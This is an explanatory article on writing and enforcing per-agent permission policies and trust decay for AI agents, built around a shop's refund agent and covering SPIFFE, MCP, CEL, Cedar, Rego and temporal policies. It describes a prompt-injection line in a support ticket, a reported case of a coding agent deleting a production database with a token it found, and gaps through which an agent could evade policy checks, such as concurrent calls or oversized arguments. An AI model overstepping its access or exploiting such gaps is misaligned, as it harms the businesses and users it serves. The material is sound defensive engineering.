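# Per-agent policies and trust decay for AI agents: how permissions that change can be written and enforced

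## The agent, its identity and the decision whether it may act

An AI agent is a program in which a language model selects each action and other software carries it out. The model reads a goal and some context, writes a request to run an operation (a tool call), and reads the result. It repeats these steps until it determines that the task is finished. Tool calls can move money, change records and send private data out of a company, so somebody has to decide which calls an agent may make.

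Decisions of this kind belong to access control, a branch of computer security much older than agents. Most access control assumes either a person with a job or a program whose steps an engineer wrote in advance, and agents fit neither assumption well. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) survey the attempts since 2024 to adapt access control to agents. They say it must give the agent enough authority for the task and keep it within the bounds its user set.

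### From a ticket to a refund

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-support agent, `support-7`, with four tools.

| Tool | What it does | Can the shop undo it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `read_ticket` | Brings a customer's message into the model's context | Nothing to undo, but the text comes from outside |
| `lookup_customer` | Reads personal data and past orders | No, once the agent has passed the data on |
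| `issue_refund` | Moves money to a customer | Sometimes, with effort |
| `send_email` | Sends information outside the company | No |

Companies already sell agents that do this work. On 30 November 2026, Amazon Web Services announced additions to its customer-service agents, including refund processing, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026).

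A customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The shop's software adds the message to the model's context, alongside the shop's standing instructions. The model writes a call to `lookup_customer`, and the software runs it and adds the order record to the context. The model then writes a call to `issue_refund` with the order number and the amount, 40. This call is only text until the payment service executes it. A company can therefore check the call before it is executed, and the check works whatever led the model to write it.

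The enforcement point holds the call back while the policy engine, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it, decides whether to grant, deny or revoke access. In the kettle example, the enforcement point holds the refund call and sends the engine the agent's identity, the tool's name, the arguments and perhaps a few other facts, such as the price of the order. The engine evaluates the shop's policy against these and returns allow or deny. The enforcement point then forwards an allowed call to the payment service or returns an error for a denied one. The model processes the error like any other result and may try another route, so the check has to cover every route to the protected operation. Security engineers call this principle complete mediation.

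### Authentication, authorisation and the access token

Authentication establishes which agent sent a call, and authorisation determines whether that agent may make that call now. The shop can be certain that `support-7` sent a request and still refuse it because the amount is $900 or the order belongs to someone else.

Online services commonly handle both matters with an access token, a string that a server issues to a program and the program attaches to its requests. The token stands for a set of permissions, called scopes, such as `refunds:write`, and it usually expires. Many are bearer tokens, which anyone holding the string can use, including someone who stole it.

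Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for accessing tools, data and other services. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that in a typical deployment trust may have to hold across several systems and organisations, not just between a user and an application. The agent's side runs an MCP client, which sends the calls. An MCP server offers the tools, in this case the shop's refund service. A separate authorisation server issues the tokens, after asking the user if necessary.

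The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how these parts work together. If a client sends a request without a token, the server returns the status code 401 and should name the scopes that the operation needs. The client then obtains a token for that particular MCP server and sends it with every HTTP request. A server must refuse tokens meant for any other server, so the refund service must reject a token issued for the ticket system. The server returns 401 if a token is invalid or expired and 403 if it is valid but lacks the right scope, so the two codes correspond roughly to authentication and authorisation. After a 403, the client may request additional scopes.

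Authorisation is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and a scope is often much broader than the permission someone intended to give. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The policy records the content and the recipient correctly, but the system that issues the credential reduces them to a general permission to send mail. The mail service would therefore accept the credential as valid even if the agent sent the summary to Bob. The shop loses its limits in the same way if "up to $50, and only to the customer on the ticket" becomes `refunds:write`. The MCP specification lets a server work out the required scopes from a request's arguments, but someone still has to write the rule for doing so.

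An agent holding a token with broad permissions can do great damage. In April 2026 a Cursor coding agent on a routine task for PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, deleted the company's production database and its backups in a single nine-second call, without being asked (Computing, *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*). The agent had found an access token in an unrelated file (Ticong 2026, *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*). The cloud provider confirmed to Chandler (2026) that the token carried full permissions (*AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*).

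### A name that the agent can prove

A rule about one agent must name that agent, and the agent must be able to prove the name is its own, because any program can type a name into a request. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for naming running software and proving the name. Its names have the form `spiffe://trust-domain/path`. The trust domain is the organisation or environment that vouches for the name. The path identifies one piece of software inside it, and the administrator chooses the path's structure. The support agent could be named `spiffe://shop.example/agents/support-7`.

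The proof is a small document that contains the name, a signature from an authority in the trust domain and, optionally, a public key. If the document is a certificate, the refund service first verifies the signature, which shows that `shop.example` issued it. The service then has the sender prove that it holds the private key matching the public one, so a copied certificate is useless without that key. The document can also be a signed text token, which has no such key check. SPIFFE's guidance warns that an attacker who intercepts a token can replay it, and recommends certificates wherever the network allows them.

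The standard recommends caution about writing the agent's permissions into the same document as its name, because services will treat whatever is in the document as true until it expires. Suppose the shop issues documents that last an hour, writes "may issue refunds" into one, and changes its mind after ten minutes. Any service that relies on the document will go on accepting refunds for another fifty minutes. The name does not go out of date in this way, so it is safer to use the document to prove the name and to look up the permissions at the moment of the call. A score that may change from one minute to the next needs to be looked up at that moment too.

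Looking things up takes time, though. Highflame's *ZeroID*, an open-source identity service that gives every agent its own SPIFFE name and short-lived tokens, lets each service choose whether to verify a token locally, without a network call, or ask the issuing server each time. The local check is faster but misses a revocation that has just happened, according to Help Net Security's *ZeroID*. For a refund, asking the server is probably worth the extra delay.

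### Why shared accounts and fixed roles fit badly

A service account is a login for software, and several programs often share one. Say the shop runs twenty support agents under a single account. If the log shows that the account refunded $900, nobody can tell which agent did it. If one agent starts to misbehave, the shop can cut it off only by disabling the account, which stops the other nineteen as well. Highflame makes this argument and uses it to sell a product, but the argument holds regardless of the product, because a decision about one agent has to be based on a record of what that agent did.

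Giving agents separate names repairs the record, but how organisations should issue and use those names is still unsettled. In a draft NIST concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked industry and government how to identify, authenticate and control agents that work with little supervision. Galluzzo (2026) reports over 600 formal responses in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

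A name alone does not limit what the agent does. The traditional way to set limits is to assign a role, a set of permissions that goes with a job. For example, everyone in customer support may issue refunds. Good roles follow the principle of least privilege, under which a person or program holds only the permissions that the task requires. An engineer can identify those permissions for an ordinary refund program by reading its code. An agent, however, assembles its sequence of calls at run time from text that mixes instructions with observations. Zhou and Zhang trace three difficulties to this: plans are incomplete when the user grants authority, information can influence the agent without granting it any authority, and effects may come late.

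A fixed role fails because the agent starts work with an incomplete plan. One ticket needs only an email, another needs a $40 refund, and a third turns out, after a lookup, to concern a gift that a different customer paid for. A role that lets the agent finish every ticket must include every permission that any ticket might need, so `support-7` can issue refunds even while it answers a question about opening hours.

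Removing the permissions that a plan does not use will not fully solve this, because the plan itself may be greedy. Zhou and Zhang write Π_q(g) for the plans that reach a goal g at an acceptable quality q, A(π) for the permissions that a plan π requires, and G for the permissions that the agent currently holds. The agent should look for

π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G.

To handle the kettle complaint, one plan looks up a single order and refunds it. Another first exports the whole customer list to an outside analysis service, to see whether the complaint resembles fraud, and then refunds the order. The second plan uses every permission it requests, so removing unused permissions would not change it, but the task never required the export. If G covers only this customer's record and a refund of up to $50, it rules out the export plan. If no plan fits inside G, the agent has to ask for a wider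 grant or accept a lesser result.

The second difficulty, influence without authority, is clear in prompt injection, where the model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. Everything the agent reads enters the same context as its instructions. Below the complaint about the kettle, a ticket can contain a line telling support staff to email the customer's full record to another address. Zhou and Zhang propose tracking what each source may decide. In their example, a trusted directory that identifies Alice as the permitted recipient supplies evidence for a choice the user has already allowed. A retrieved document that contains an instruction to copy in Bob would give the agent new authority, which the document has no right to grant. Restricting a source to one-word answers doesn't solve the problem, since a "yes" to the question whether a draft is approved for release can lead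 the agent to send confidential data outside the organization.

So a ticket may be evidence that the kettle broke, but it can't establish that a manager approved $900. An enforcement point can enforce this distinction without understanding the text, for instance by comparing the email's recipient with the address on the customer's record. It is much weaker against a lie that stays within the limits, so a customer who falsely reports a broken kettle still gets a permitted $40 refund.

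Late effects cause trouble even when nobody is lying. If the agent queues an email on Friday and the manager withdraws approval on Saturday, the email may still go out on Monday because Friday's check was correct at the time. If the payment service doesn't respond to a $40 refund request, the agent may send it again, and the customer may receive $80. Ordinary systems catch such repeats by giving both attempts the same identifier, but an agent may re-plan after the failure and send two $20 refunds instead, which the system won't recognise as a repeat. A helper agent may also keep working with a valid token after the agent that started it has changed its plan. Withdrawing the token stops the next call, but it doesn't cancel a refund already submitted or recall an email already sent.

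A shared role can be enough when agents are interchangeable. If all twenty support agents run the same software on the same kind of ticket, twenty separate policies would be much the same, and each would need upkeep. One role with tight limits on amounts and recipients would protect the shop about as well, until an agent takes on a different job or builds up a worse record than the others.

### A written rule and a changing number

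A per-agent policy is useful when one agent's job differs from the others'. It names a single agent, such as `support-7`, and limits the tools, amounts and recipients open to it. The policy is written in a language such as CEL, and a host program evaluates its conditions at each call. It can be very exact, but its author has to write it before knowing how the agent will behave.

A trust score is a number, kept for each agent identity, that summarises the agent's recorded conduct. Trust decay lowers the score when time passes without new evidence or when the agent does something abnormal, and the agent loses permissions as its score falls. The score can change without anyone rewriting a rule, but it contains no information about which customer may receive which refund.

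A policy can use a trust score through a rule that tests it. NIST's definition of the policy engine allows for this by listing a "trust algorithm" among the things on which the engine bases its decision. Highflame's software has a simple version, in which an operator can require a trust level before an agent obtains a token. The three levels run from unverified to first-party. The operator assigns them at registration, and they do not fall automatically.

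If the shop's rule uses a numeric score instead of the label, it might allow `support-7` to refund up to $50 as long as its score is at least 0.8. On Monday the score is 0.85 and the $40 refund goes through. On Tuesday the agent looks up forty customers who have nothing to do with any ticket, and the score drops to 0.70. On Wednesday the agent can't give a refund to another customer with a broken $40 kettle. Nobody has changed the policy, but whoever chose the formula for the score indirectly decided that the agent would lose this permission.

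## Writing one agent's policy in CEL

In CEL, the rule that stopped Wednesday's refund takes one line:

```
args.amount <= 50.0 && agent.trust >= 0.8
```

A CEL expression computes one value from named inputs, and in a policy that value is almost always true or false. The symbol `&&` means "and". CEL has no words for "allow" and "deny", so the program that embeds it, called the host, determines what happens when an expression is true. The host also determines which inputs an author can use. As a result, two products can both offer CEL conditions while only one can express a refund cap.

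### From text to a decision

The host's developer first declares the variables and their types. For the shop, `agent.trust` is a decimal number, `tool.name` is text, and `args` is a map that holds the arguments the model wrote. A parser turns the rule into a tree, and a type checker checks the tree for operations that can't work. It rejects `agent.trust >= "high"`, for example, because CEL can't compare a number with text. The host keeps the checked rule as a small program. At each tool call, it fills in the variables and runs the program. With an amount of 40 and a score of 0.85, both halves of the rule are true, so the result is true.

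The type check is optional, though CEL's developers strongly encourage it. Agent policies need it for tool arguments, but different tools take different arguments and the host usually can't declare them all. The checker can catch a typo like `agent.trsut` before the rule goes live, but a rule with `args.amuont` passes the check and fails on the first refund. Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines and uses CEL for its own rules, has the same gap between its typed and untyped variables. SecureAuth, which sells a gateway for agents' tool calls, narrows the gap by reading the tools' input schemas. According to its *Access Policies*, its editor shows the author how many of the tools under a rule define a given argument.

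### What the language leaves out

CEL has no unbounded loops, no way to change a variable and no way to read a file or call another service. A program "only computes an output from its inputs", according to CEL's *Language Definition*, and it always terminates. A badly written rule can give the wrong answer, but evaluating it can't send the customer's record anywhere. The same inputs always give the same answer, so an auditor who has them can replay a decision months later. The drawback is that a rule can read a trust score but can't lower it, so other software has to maintain the score.

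Google, which publishes CEL, advertises that it "evaluates in linear time". This is about right for simple rules. The language's basic operations take time at most on the order of P × I, where P is the size of the expression and I is the size of its inputs, and P is fixed once the expression is written. Searching for one text inside another can take longer.

The claim fails for nested list operations. The operation `all` tests a condition on every element of a list, and the language definition has an example that nests it:

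```
[0,1].all(x, [0,1].all(x, ... 1/0 ...))
```

Each level doubles the work. The division by zero at the bottom produces an error instead of false, so `all` can't stop early. With 30 levels, the evaluator attempts 2³⁰ divisions, about a billion, for an expression of fewer than 400 characters.

Limiting the length of a rule doesn't solve this. The 1,024-byte cap in SecureAuth's *CEL condition reference* leaves room for 78 such levels, so a host also needs to limit nesting or computation. Kubernetes measures computation in units that don't depend on the machine. A comparison counts as 1 unit, and a pattern search counts as roughly the length of the pattern times the length of the text, so searching a 5,000-character ticket for a 20-character pattern takes about 100,000 units. Google (2023) explained that because CEL has no unbounded loops, a host can compute a rule's worst case before accepting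 it and refuse the rule if it needs too much computation. Kubernetes also keeps a running count during evaluation and stops with an error when the budget runs out. These limits matter to a company that runs rules written by its customers. The shop's own rules, with a handful of comparisons each, will never come near them.

### Missing fields and errors

Suppose the model writes a refund call without an amount, and the payment service treats a missing amount as a full refund. CEL can't evaluate `args.amount <= 50.0`, so it returns an error instead of true or false. An author can't catch the error, but `&&` and `||` ("or") can keep it from becoming the result of the whole expression. Regardless of order, `&&` returns false if one side is false, and `||` returns true if one side is true, even when the other side is an error.

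In an allow rule, the error is harmless as long as the host grants access only on `true`, because the rule then doesn't permit the refund. But suppose the shop's policy instead allowed every refund and denied those where `args.amount > 50.0`. If the host treats an error as "this rule doesn't match", it skips the deny rule, the allow rule still applies, and a $900 order gets refunded in full.

Products differ in how they handle a rule that produces an error. In agentgateway, a gateway for agents' traffic, a deny rule that produces an error does not deny the request. agentgateway's *HTTP authorization* warns about this and offers a third kind of rule, `require`, which refuses the request unless its condition is true. In SecureAuth, a deny rule that produces an error still denies the request. An older version of SecureAuth's documentation said that rules with invalid conditions were "skipped"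 and called this failing closed, with no exception for deny rules.

Google Cloud's documentation is inconsistent about when a rule in its general deny policies applies. According to *Deny policies*, the rule applies if its condition is true or can't be evaluated, but according to the API reference, it applies only if the condition is true. A company that depends on a deny rule should test it with a malformed call.

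Authors can also write deny rules that give the right answer on either kind of host:

```
!has(args.amount) || args.amount > 50.0
```

`has` tests whether a field is present and `!` means "not", so when the amount is missing, the first half is true and CEL ignores the error in the second half. An amount sent as text, such as "900", would still cause an error, so a careful author also tests the amount's type. The rule should also name the tool it applies to. If the host denies any call whose rule produces an error, a bare `args.amount > 50.0` applied to every tool would block every email, because emails have no amount.

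Cost limits make this worse if the host ignores deny rules that fail with an error. On such a host, an agent might get past a rule that searches an argument by sending one so long that the search exceeds the limit and fails.

A missing value doesn't always produce an error. When the host supplies inputs as a structured message with declared fields, an unset number reads as 0 and an unset true-or-false field reads as false. A missing trust score therefore fails the test `>= 0.8`, which is the safe outcome, but a missing risk score, also read as 0, would make the agent look harmless.

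### A policy for support-7

The example below is a full policy for the shop's agent. The layout around the CEL conditions is invented, since each product has its own. A request passes if at least one allow rule is true and no deny rule is true. An allow rule that produces an error grants no permission, and a deny rule that produces an error denies the request.

```
agent: spiffe://shop.example/agents/support-7

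allow   tool.name == "read_ticket"

allow   tool.name == "lookup_customer" &&
        args.customer_id == ticket.customer_id

allow   tool.name == "issue_refund" &&
        args.order_id == ticket.order_id &&
        args.amount > 0.0 && args.amount <= 50.0 &&
        agent.trust >= 0.8

allow   tool.name == "send_email" &&
        args.to == ticket.customer_email

deny    tool.name == "issue_refund" &&
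        (!has(args.amount) || args.amount > ticket.order_price)
```

The variables under `ticket` have to come from the shop's ticket system. If the host took them from the model's call, a model misled by an injected instruction could supply any customer and a matching ticket.

| Request | Refund allow rule | Deny rule | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $40 for the $40 kettle, score 0.85 | True | False | Allow |
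| Kettle refund with no amount, score 0.85 | Error | True | Deny |
| $40 for the $40 kettle, score 0.70 | False | False | Deny |

The refund in the last row is denied because the agent has lost the only rule that permitted it, though no rule forbids it. The agent can still read tickets and write to the customer. A $45 refund on a $30 toaster is under the cap, so only the deny rule, which compares the refund with the order's price, stops it. None of these rules stops the agent from refunding the kettle twice, because each call is judged on its own. Limiting the total requires a record of past calls.

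### Which products could run it

Agent Gateway is Google Cloud's checkpoint for traffic from agents to tools, other agents and websites. An administrator writes rules for one or more agent identities, in the SPIFFE format described earlier. Each rule can allow, deny or do both under CEL conditions, and a deny overrides an allow. In an example from Google Cloud's *IAM Access policies overview*, one rule lets a customer-support agent read tickets and another forbids it to delete or update database records. Google Cloud recommends starting in the gateway's dry-run mode, which evaluates the rules without blocking anything.

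Its conditions can test the name of the tool server, the name of the tool and four hints about the tool's behaviour. For sites that the company hasn't registered, they can also test the host, path and HTTP method. The published list of attributes doesn't include tool arguments or a trust score, and conditions on registered tools can test only equality and membership in a list. The shop's $50 cap therefore can't be written as a condition. The shop could instead have the payment service offer a second tool, `issue_small_refund`, that refuses anything above $50, and allow `support-7` to use only that tool. This would work, but the cap would be in the payment service's code instead of the policy.

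A condition in SecureAuth can use four variables. `agent` and `user` identify the agent and the person behind it, `mcp` describes the server and the tool, and `request` holds the caller's network address and the call's arguments. The refund cap becomes `request.args.amount <= 50.0`. The gateway also refuses any call that repeats an argument name. Otherwise, a call could contain the amount twice, first as 40 and then as 900, and the gateway might check one while the payment service uses the other.

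It has no trust score either. An administrator could approximate one with a tag such as `trusted` and have outside software remove the tag when the score falls. But SecureAuth attaches tags to a type of agent, so all twenty support agents might lose the tag together. Rules also take effect when an agent connects, and an open session keeps the rules it started with. If a rule selects agents by tag, removing the tag may therefore do nothing to an agent that is already connected.

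The developer TristonianJones proposed a richer, standard set of variables for AI policies in *Initial draft at AI attributes and policy function helper declarations*, pull request 509 to CEL's specification repository, `cel-expr/cel-spec`. The request was still open as of July 2026, so the variables were not part of CEL. In the draft, CEL's *AI Policy Attributes*, a rule can read the agent's verified name, the call's arguments, the conversation history and whether the user confirmed the action. The shop could use that last field to allow refunds above $50 once a person has approved them.

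The draft also has a field called `agent.context.trust`, which rates the data in the model's context, not the agent. For instance, the context may be rated untrusted when a web page has entered it. Even an agent with a perfect record would have an untrusted context as soon as it opened a customer's ticket. A host could pass a trust score for the agent in `agent.auth.claims`, which holds facts from the agent's token, but the score then couldn't change until the token expired.

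| Condition in the shop's policy | Google Cloud | SecureAuth | Draft from CEL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applies to `support-7` only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool is `issue_refund` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amount is at most $50 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Order is the one on the ticket | No | No | Only if the host adds the ticket as metadata |
| Trust score is at least 0.8 | No | No, though a tag can stand in | Only as a claim in the token |

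Even where two products can express the same condition, the shop would have to rewrite it to move from one to the other. Kubernetes Agentic Networking's *Dynamic Auth*, a provisional proposal for agents running on Kubernetes, standardises where a CEL rule goes but leaves the variables to each product. In the proposal's example, `request.path` includes the query string in the proxy Envoy but excludes it in agentgateway, so the same rule can run on both and give different results.

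A shared vocabulary wouldn't remove every difference, because a gateway can only report what passes through it. One commenter on the CEL draft pointed out that a network proxy can verify the agent's name on its own, but findings about the model's context would probably have to come from the agent's side. A rule that uses those findings would then depend on information from the system it is meant to restrain.

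### Labels supplied by someone else

Google's attributes include `read_only_hint` and `destructive_hint`, which follow a Model Context Protocol convention in which a tool's supplier declares how the tool behaves. A rule that allows every read-only tool is short and covers tools that don't exist yet, but it lets the supplier decide what the agent may do. If an outside analytics firm marks its `score_complaint` tool as read-only but the tool stores every customer record it receives, the gateway will still allow the call.

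Even an accurate hint can be the wrong test. `lookup_customer` changes nothing but exposes personal data. A web search also changes nothing, but it sends the search terms, which could include a customer's address, to another company.

Hints are safer in deny rules, since a supplier who declares a tool destructive can only lose access by doing so. But in the draft's message format, an unset `destructive` field reads as false, so a rule that denies destructive tools misses every tool whose supplier left the field unset. With four tools, the shop is better off listing their names. If it had hundreds, its own staff could label them, which SecureAuth's tool tags allow.

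The draft has an example that goes wrong in a different way. Its comment describes blocking the "lethal trifecta", meaning tool calls that are destructive, interact with the open world and produce untrusted output. The expression underneath goes through the parts of the agent's input, picks out the tool calls and tests one of the three properties:

```
!part.tool_call.spec().annotations.output_trust.level
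  in ['trusted', 'trusted_1p']
```

As intended, this would match any tool whose output isn't trusted. `read_ticket` is such a tool, because customers write the tickets, and the support agent couldn't begin its work. As written, it probably wouldn't run at all. In CEL's grammar `!` binds more tightly than `in`, so the expression tries to negate a piece of text before looking for it in the list, and a type checker should reject that. A corrected version tests all three conditions and puts brackets around the membership test:

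```
agent.input.parts.exists(part,
  has(part.tool_call) &&
  part.tool_call.spec().annotations.destructive &&
  part.tool_call.spec().annotations.open_world &&
  !(part.tool_call.spec().annotations.output_trust.level
    in ['trusted', 'trusted_1p']))
```

Another of the draft's examples is meant to be true if *any* of three threats, including prompt injection and jailbreaks, appears in the context. But it calls a function named `hasAll`, which the draft defines as requiring every item on the list, so it would miss a ticket whose only threat is an ordinary prompt injection. Reviewers may well fix these mistakes before anything is merged. But the people who wrote these rules know CEL well, and the code still doesn't match the comments stating its purpose, even though each rule is only a few lines long.

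Even the corrected trifecta rule applies to only one tool at a time. In the shop, `read_ticket` brings in the untrusted text and `send_email` sends data out, but neither tool has all three properties.

### Cedar and Rego

Two other languages are common in this area. Amazon developed Cedar specifically for access control. In Cedar, the core of the refund rule looks like this, with the score as a percentage because Cedar's ordinary numbers are whole:

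```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"support-7",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
) when { context.amount <= 50 && context.trust >= 80 };
```

Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, a widely used open-source policy engine:

```
default allow := false

allow if {
  input.agent == "support-7"
  input.tool == "issue_refund"
  input.amount <= 50
  input.trust >= 0.8
}
```

Cedar's built-in logic allows a request only if some `permit` rule applies and no `forbid` rule does, so an empty policy denies everything. In Rego the author writes the default, here in the first line. CEL has no default, so each host sets its own. With only deny rules, agentgateway allows every request they don't match, but once an allow rule is added, it denies any request that no allow rule matches. SecureAuth denies by default but gives each new organisation a rule that allows everything, so the shop's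 list of permissions would restrict nothing until someone removed that rule. SecureAuth also applies the first rule that matches, so the shop would have to place its deny rule above the refund rule.

Rego can express the most. It has helper rules and can search large amounts of loaded data, for example to check whether the manager who approved a refund still works in the right department. CEL and Cedar can use such a fact only if the host looks it up first. Cedar can use a stored trust score that the host passes in as a number, but AWS lists signals that a guardrail computes at the moment of the call among the conditions that plain Cedar can't express.

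Cedar is less expressive, but its policies are easier to analyze. They refer only to things declared in a schema, and a tool translates them into logical formulas. According to *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026), the tool can decide whether one policy permits only requests that another also permits. If not, it returns a request that the first permits and the second refuses. The shop could change a rule and check, over all possible requests and not only those in a test file, whether the new version permits anything the old one refused. CEL has been catching up since August 2026, when Google announced formal verification for it in *Securing the agentic era* (2026). Rego authors mostly rely on tests.

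A company often chooses its policy language when it picks a gateway. SecureAuth uses Rego in its general access product, as its *how policies work* describes, and CEL in its gateway for agents. Any of the three languages would work for the shop's policy, and whether the host passes in the refund amount and the score matters far more than the syntax.

### One policy each, or a shared template

Separate policies for the twenty support agents would come to a hundred rules. If the refund rule turned out to need a check for a missing amount, someone would have to add it twenty times, and any copy they missed would keep the error. The proposal for Kubernetes starts from a harder case, in which new agents appear without warning, so nobody can list them in advance.

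A template keeps one copy of the rule and moves the differences into a table:

```
tool.name == "issue_refund" &&
args.order_id == ticket.order_id &&
args.amount > 0.0 && args.amount <= limits.refund_cap &&
agent.trust >= limits.min_trust
```

| Agent | `refund_cap` | `min_trust` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `support-7` | 50.0 | 0.8 |
| `support-8` | 50.0 | 0.8 |
| `returns-2` | 200.0 | 0.9 |

At each call, the host looks up the agent's verified name and fills in `limits` from that agent's row. The policy is still per-agent in effect, since each agent has its own cap and threshold. An agent without a row gets an error, which in an allow rule means no refund.

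A mistake in a template's shared rule affects all the agents at once, so a change should have a dry run first. The table is also part of the policy. Someone who doesn't know CEL can change 50.0 to 5000.0, and the people who review rules could miss it, so edits to the table need the same approval as edits to the rule text. Tags carry the same risk, because relabelling an agent can change what it may do even if the rules stay the same.

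The shop should probably use a template for the twenty support agents and write a separate policy only when an agent needs a different kind of rule. `returns-2` fits in the table if it only refunds larger sums. If it also has to wait until the warehouse has scanned the returned parcel, that condition makes no sense for the other agents. The shop could add the condition to the template behind a switch such as `limits.needs_scan`, but after five or six switches nobody can tell from the template what any one agent may do.

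## Rules that depend on what the agent has already done

The policy for `support-7` lets the agent refund the same kettle twice because its decisions are stateless. A stateless decision depends only on the current request r, so it can be written f(r). A history-dependent decision, written f(r, h), also depends on a list of earlier events, h, so it can allow a $40 refund and later deny an identical request because h includes the first refund.

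In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker (2026), who works on agent policy at Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives two rules for refunds: a refund may not exceed the original price, and each order gets only one refund. An engine can check the first rule by comparing two numbers in the request. The second depends on what the agent has already done, so the engine needs a record of past calls to check it. The Cedar policy printed in the post only keeps refunds below $500.

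### Two permitted calls, one leak

Suppose the shop also lets `support-7` email its courier about damaged parcels. The agent looks up the customer who bought the kettle and then emails the courier. The policy allows both calls, even if the agent pastes the whole customer record into the email and so gives the courier a home address, a phone number and three years of orders.

An agent can leak a secret without being attacked. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) point out in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* that, while the agent is doing its task, a read tool can put a secret into the model's context and an ordinary send can then leak it.

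AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* gives a hospital's rule against this. Once an agent has read a patient's chart, it may not call any outside service for the rest of the session, though the same call is allowed in a session without patient data. In the shop, that rule would block nearly every damage report, since the agent almost always looks up the customer first. The shop would do better with a `report_damage` tool that accepts only a parcel number, because the policy wouldn't have to track what the agent had already done. This works only if someone can specify in advance exactly what the outside party needs.

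### Passing the history in

The simplest way to give a stateless engine a memory is to keep the memory somewhere else. The host counts refunds and hands the count to the engine with each request:

```
tool.name == "issue_refund" && history.refunds_for_order == 0
```

`agent.trust` works in the same way, except that it compresses a much longer history into one number.

Cedar also relies on the software around it to supply facts about what the agent has already done, because it doesn't keep track of them itself. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, had a language model turn a medical-records policy into Cedar rules and replayed recorded agent runs against them. They describe Cedar as "stateless by design" and leave rules about the order of actions to future work. Yet some of the rules that blocked calls in their replay depend on earlier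 actions. One, whose name indicates that the agent must already have retrieved the patient, fired 175 times, and another, which limits a session to a single patient, fired 50 times.

This approach requires a developer to foresee every counter the rules will need. If the shop later decides that an agent may look up at most five different customers an hour, a developer has to add code that counts distinct customers before anyone can write the rule. The record also has to be complete and in the right order. Millstone and colleagues allow for "trusted external state" in their formal model, but they didn't test rules about time or counts. In their 3,621 trials, a checkpoint outside the agent cut the rate of leaks and forbidden effects from 57.6% to 0.2% in the main comparison, which is a strong result for checks on single exchanges but doesn't show whether rules that depend on history work.

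### A permission for one hour

Even a rule with very little history in it can be awkward to write. Say that at 14:00 a manager allows `support-7` to refund up to $200 for one hour. Cedar can compare dates, so the manager's decision becomes:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"support-7",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
) when {
  context.amount <= 200 &&
  context.now < datetime("2026-12-07T15:00:00Z")
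};
```

The rule contains an end time that somebody had to work out, rather than a duration of one hour, so the next one-hour permission will need another rule with another date. From 15:00 this rule can never apply again, but it stays in the policy store and the engine keeps evaluating it. Twenty agents with five temporary permissions each per day would leave 36,500 expired rules after a year unless other software deleted them.

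That software can't easily tell which rules to delete, because expired rules and rules that haven't started yet both evaluate to false. Cedar's analysis tools treat the date as one more condition, so they can't confirm that a permission will end. The host also has to supply `context.now`. If it doesn't, Cedar skips the rule with an error, which is harmless here but would disable a `forbid` rule.

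Cedar users have asked for an expiry date attached to the policy, such as an `@expires` annotation, which the engine would enforce and cleanup tools could read. Without that feature, the shop could keep one permanent rule that compares the time with a `refund_until` value stored for each agent. The manager would change that value in a table, and no old rules would pile up.

### Temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

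Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's platform for running agents, and its gateway is the enforcement point for their tool calls. The gateway can keep a history of those calls and evaluate rules against it, which AWS calls temporal policies. Their language, Dogwood, extends Cedar. With the gateway's name shortened, a rule against the second kettle refund could look like this:

```
forbid (
  principal,
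  action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
) when temporal {
  formerly within 24h
    AgentCore::Action::"Shop___issue_refund"::response{
      eventResource: resource,
      input.order_id: context.input.order_id
    }
};
```

The condition checks for a refund in the past 24 hours with the same order number as the current call. The word `response` limits the check to refund calls that succeeded. According to AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, the gateway records a `request` event when it authorises a call, a `response` when the tool returns successfully, and an `error` when the gateway denies the call or the tool fails.

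The rule works if the agent makes one call at a time. If the model writes two refund calls together, the second can reach the gateway before the first has finished. No response exists yet, so both go through. Replacing `response` with `request` would block every refund, because the current call counts as a request and would match itself. The shop has to count the requests for that order and forbid the call when the count is above one.

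InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes the same problem with money transfers. Three transfers of $2,000 arrive at once under a $5,000 cap. If the rule adds up responses, the total is still zero when each transfer is checked, so all three go through and $6,000 is sent. Adding up requests instead stops the third transfer.

AWS's example of a one-time approval seems to have this gap. It permits a transfer if an approval exists and no transfer has *completed* since, so two transfers sent together could use the same approval. AWS tells developers to wait for each response before sending the next call, but an agent that needs restraining may send both at once. Counting requests also has a drawback. If the payment service fails after the gateway has authorised a refund, the request still counts, and the shop can't retry until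 the window has passed.

AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) works through seven rules for a private-banking agent. One, called "progressive trust decay", is meant to stop the agent from trading after 15 minutes without contact from its human adviser. The rule uses no trust score, and the permission depends directly on the time since the last contact. As printed, however, the rule is backwards, because it permits trades *unless* the adviser has been in contact within 15 minutes. Changing `permit` to `forbid` would fix it, provided another rule permits trades.

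Some of the other rules are separate `permit` rules for the same trade, and a trade needs only one applicable permit to go through. A $15,000 trade satisfies the rule that requires approval only for trades of $25,000 or more, so it would go through even if the agent had never looked up the market price. A requirement that every trade must meet should be written as a `forbid` rule with an exception.

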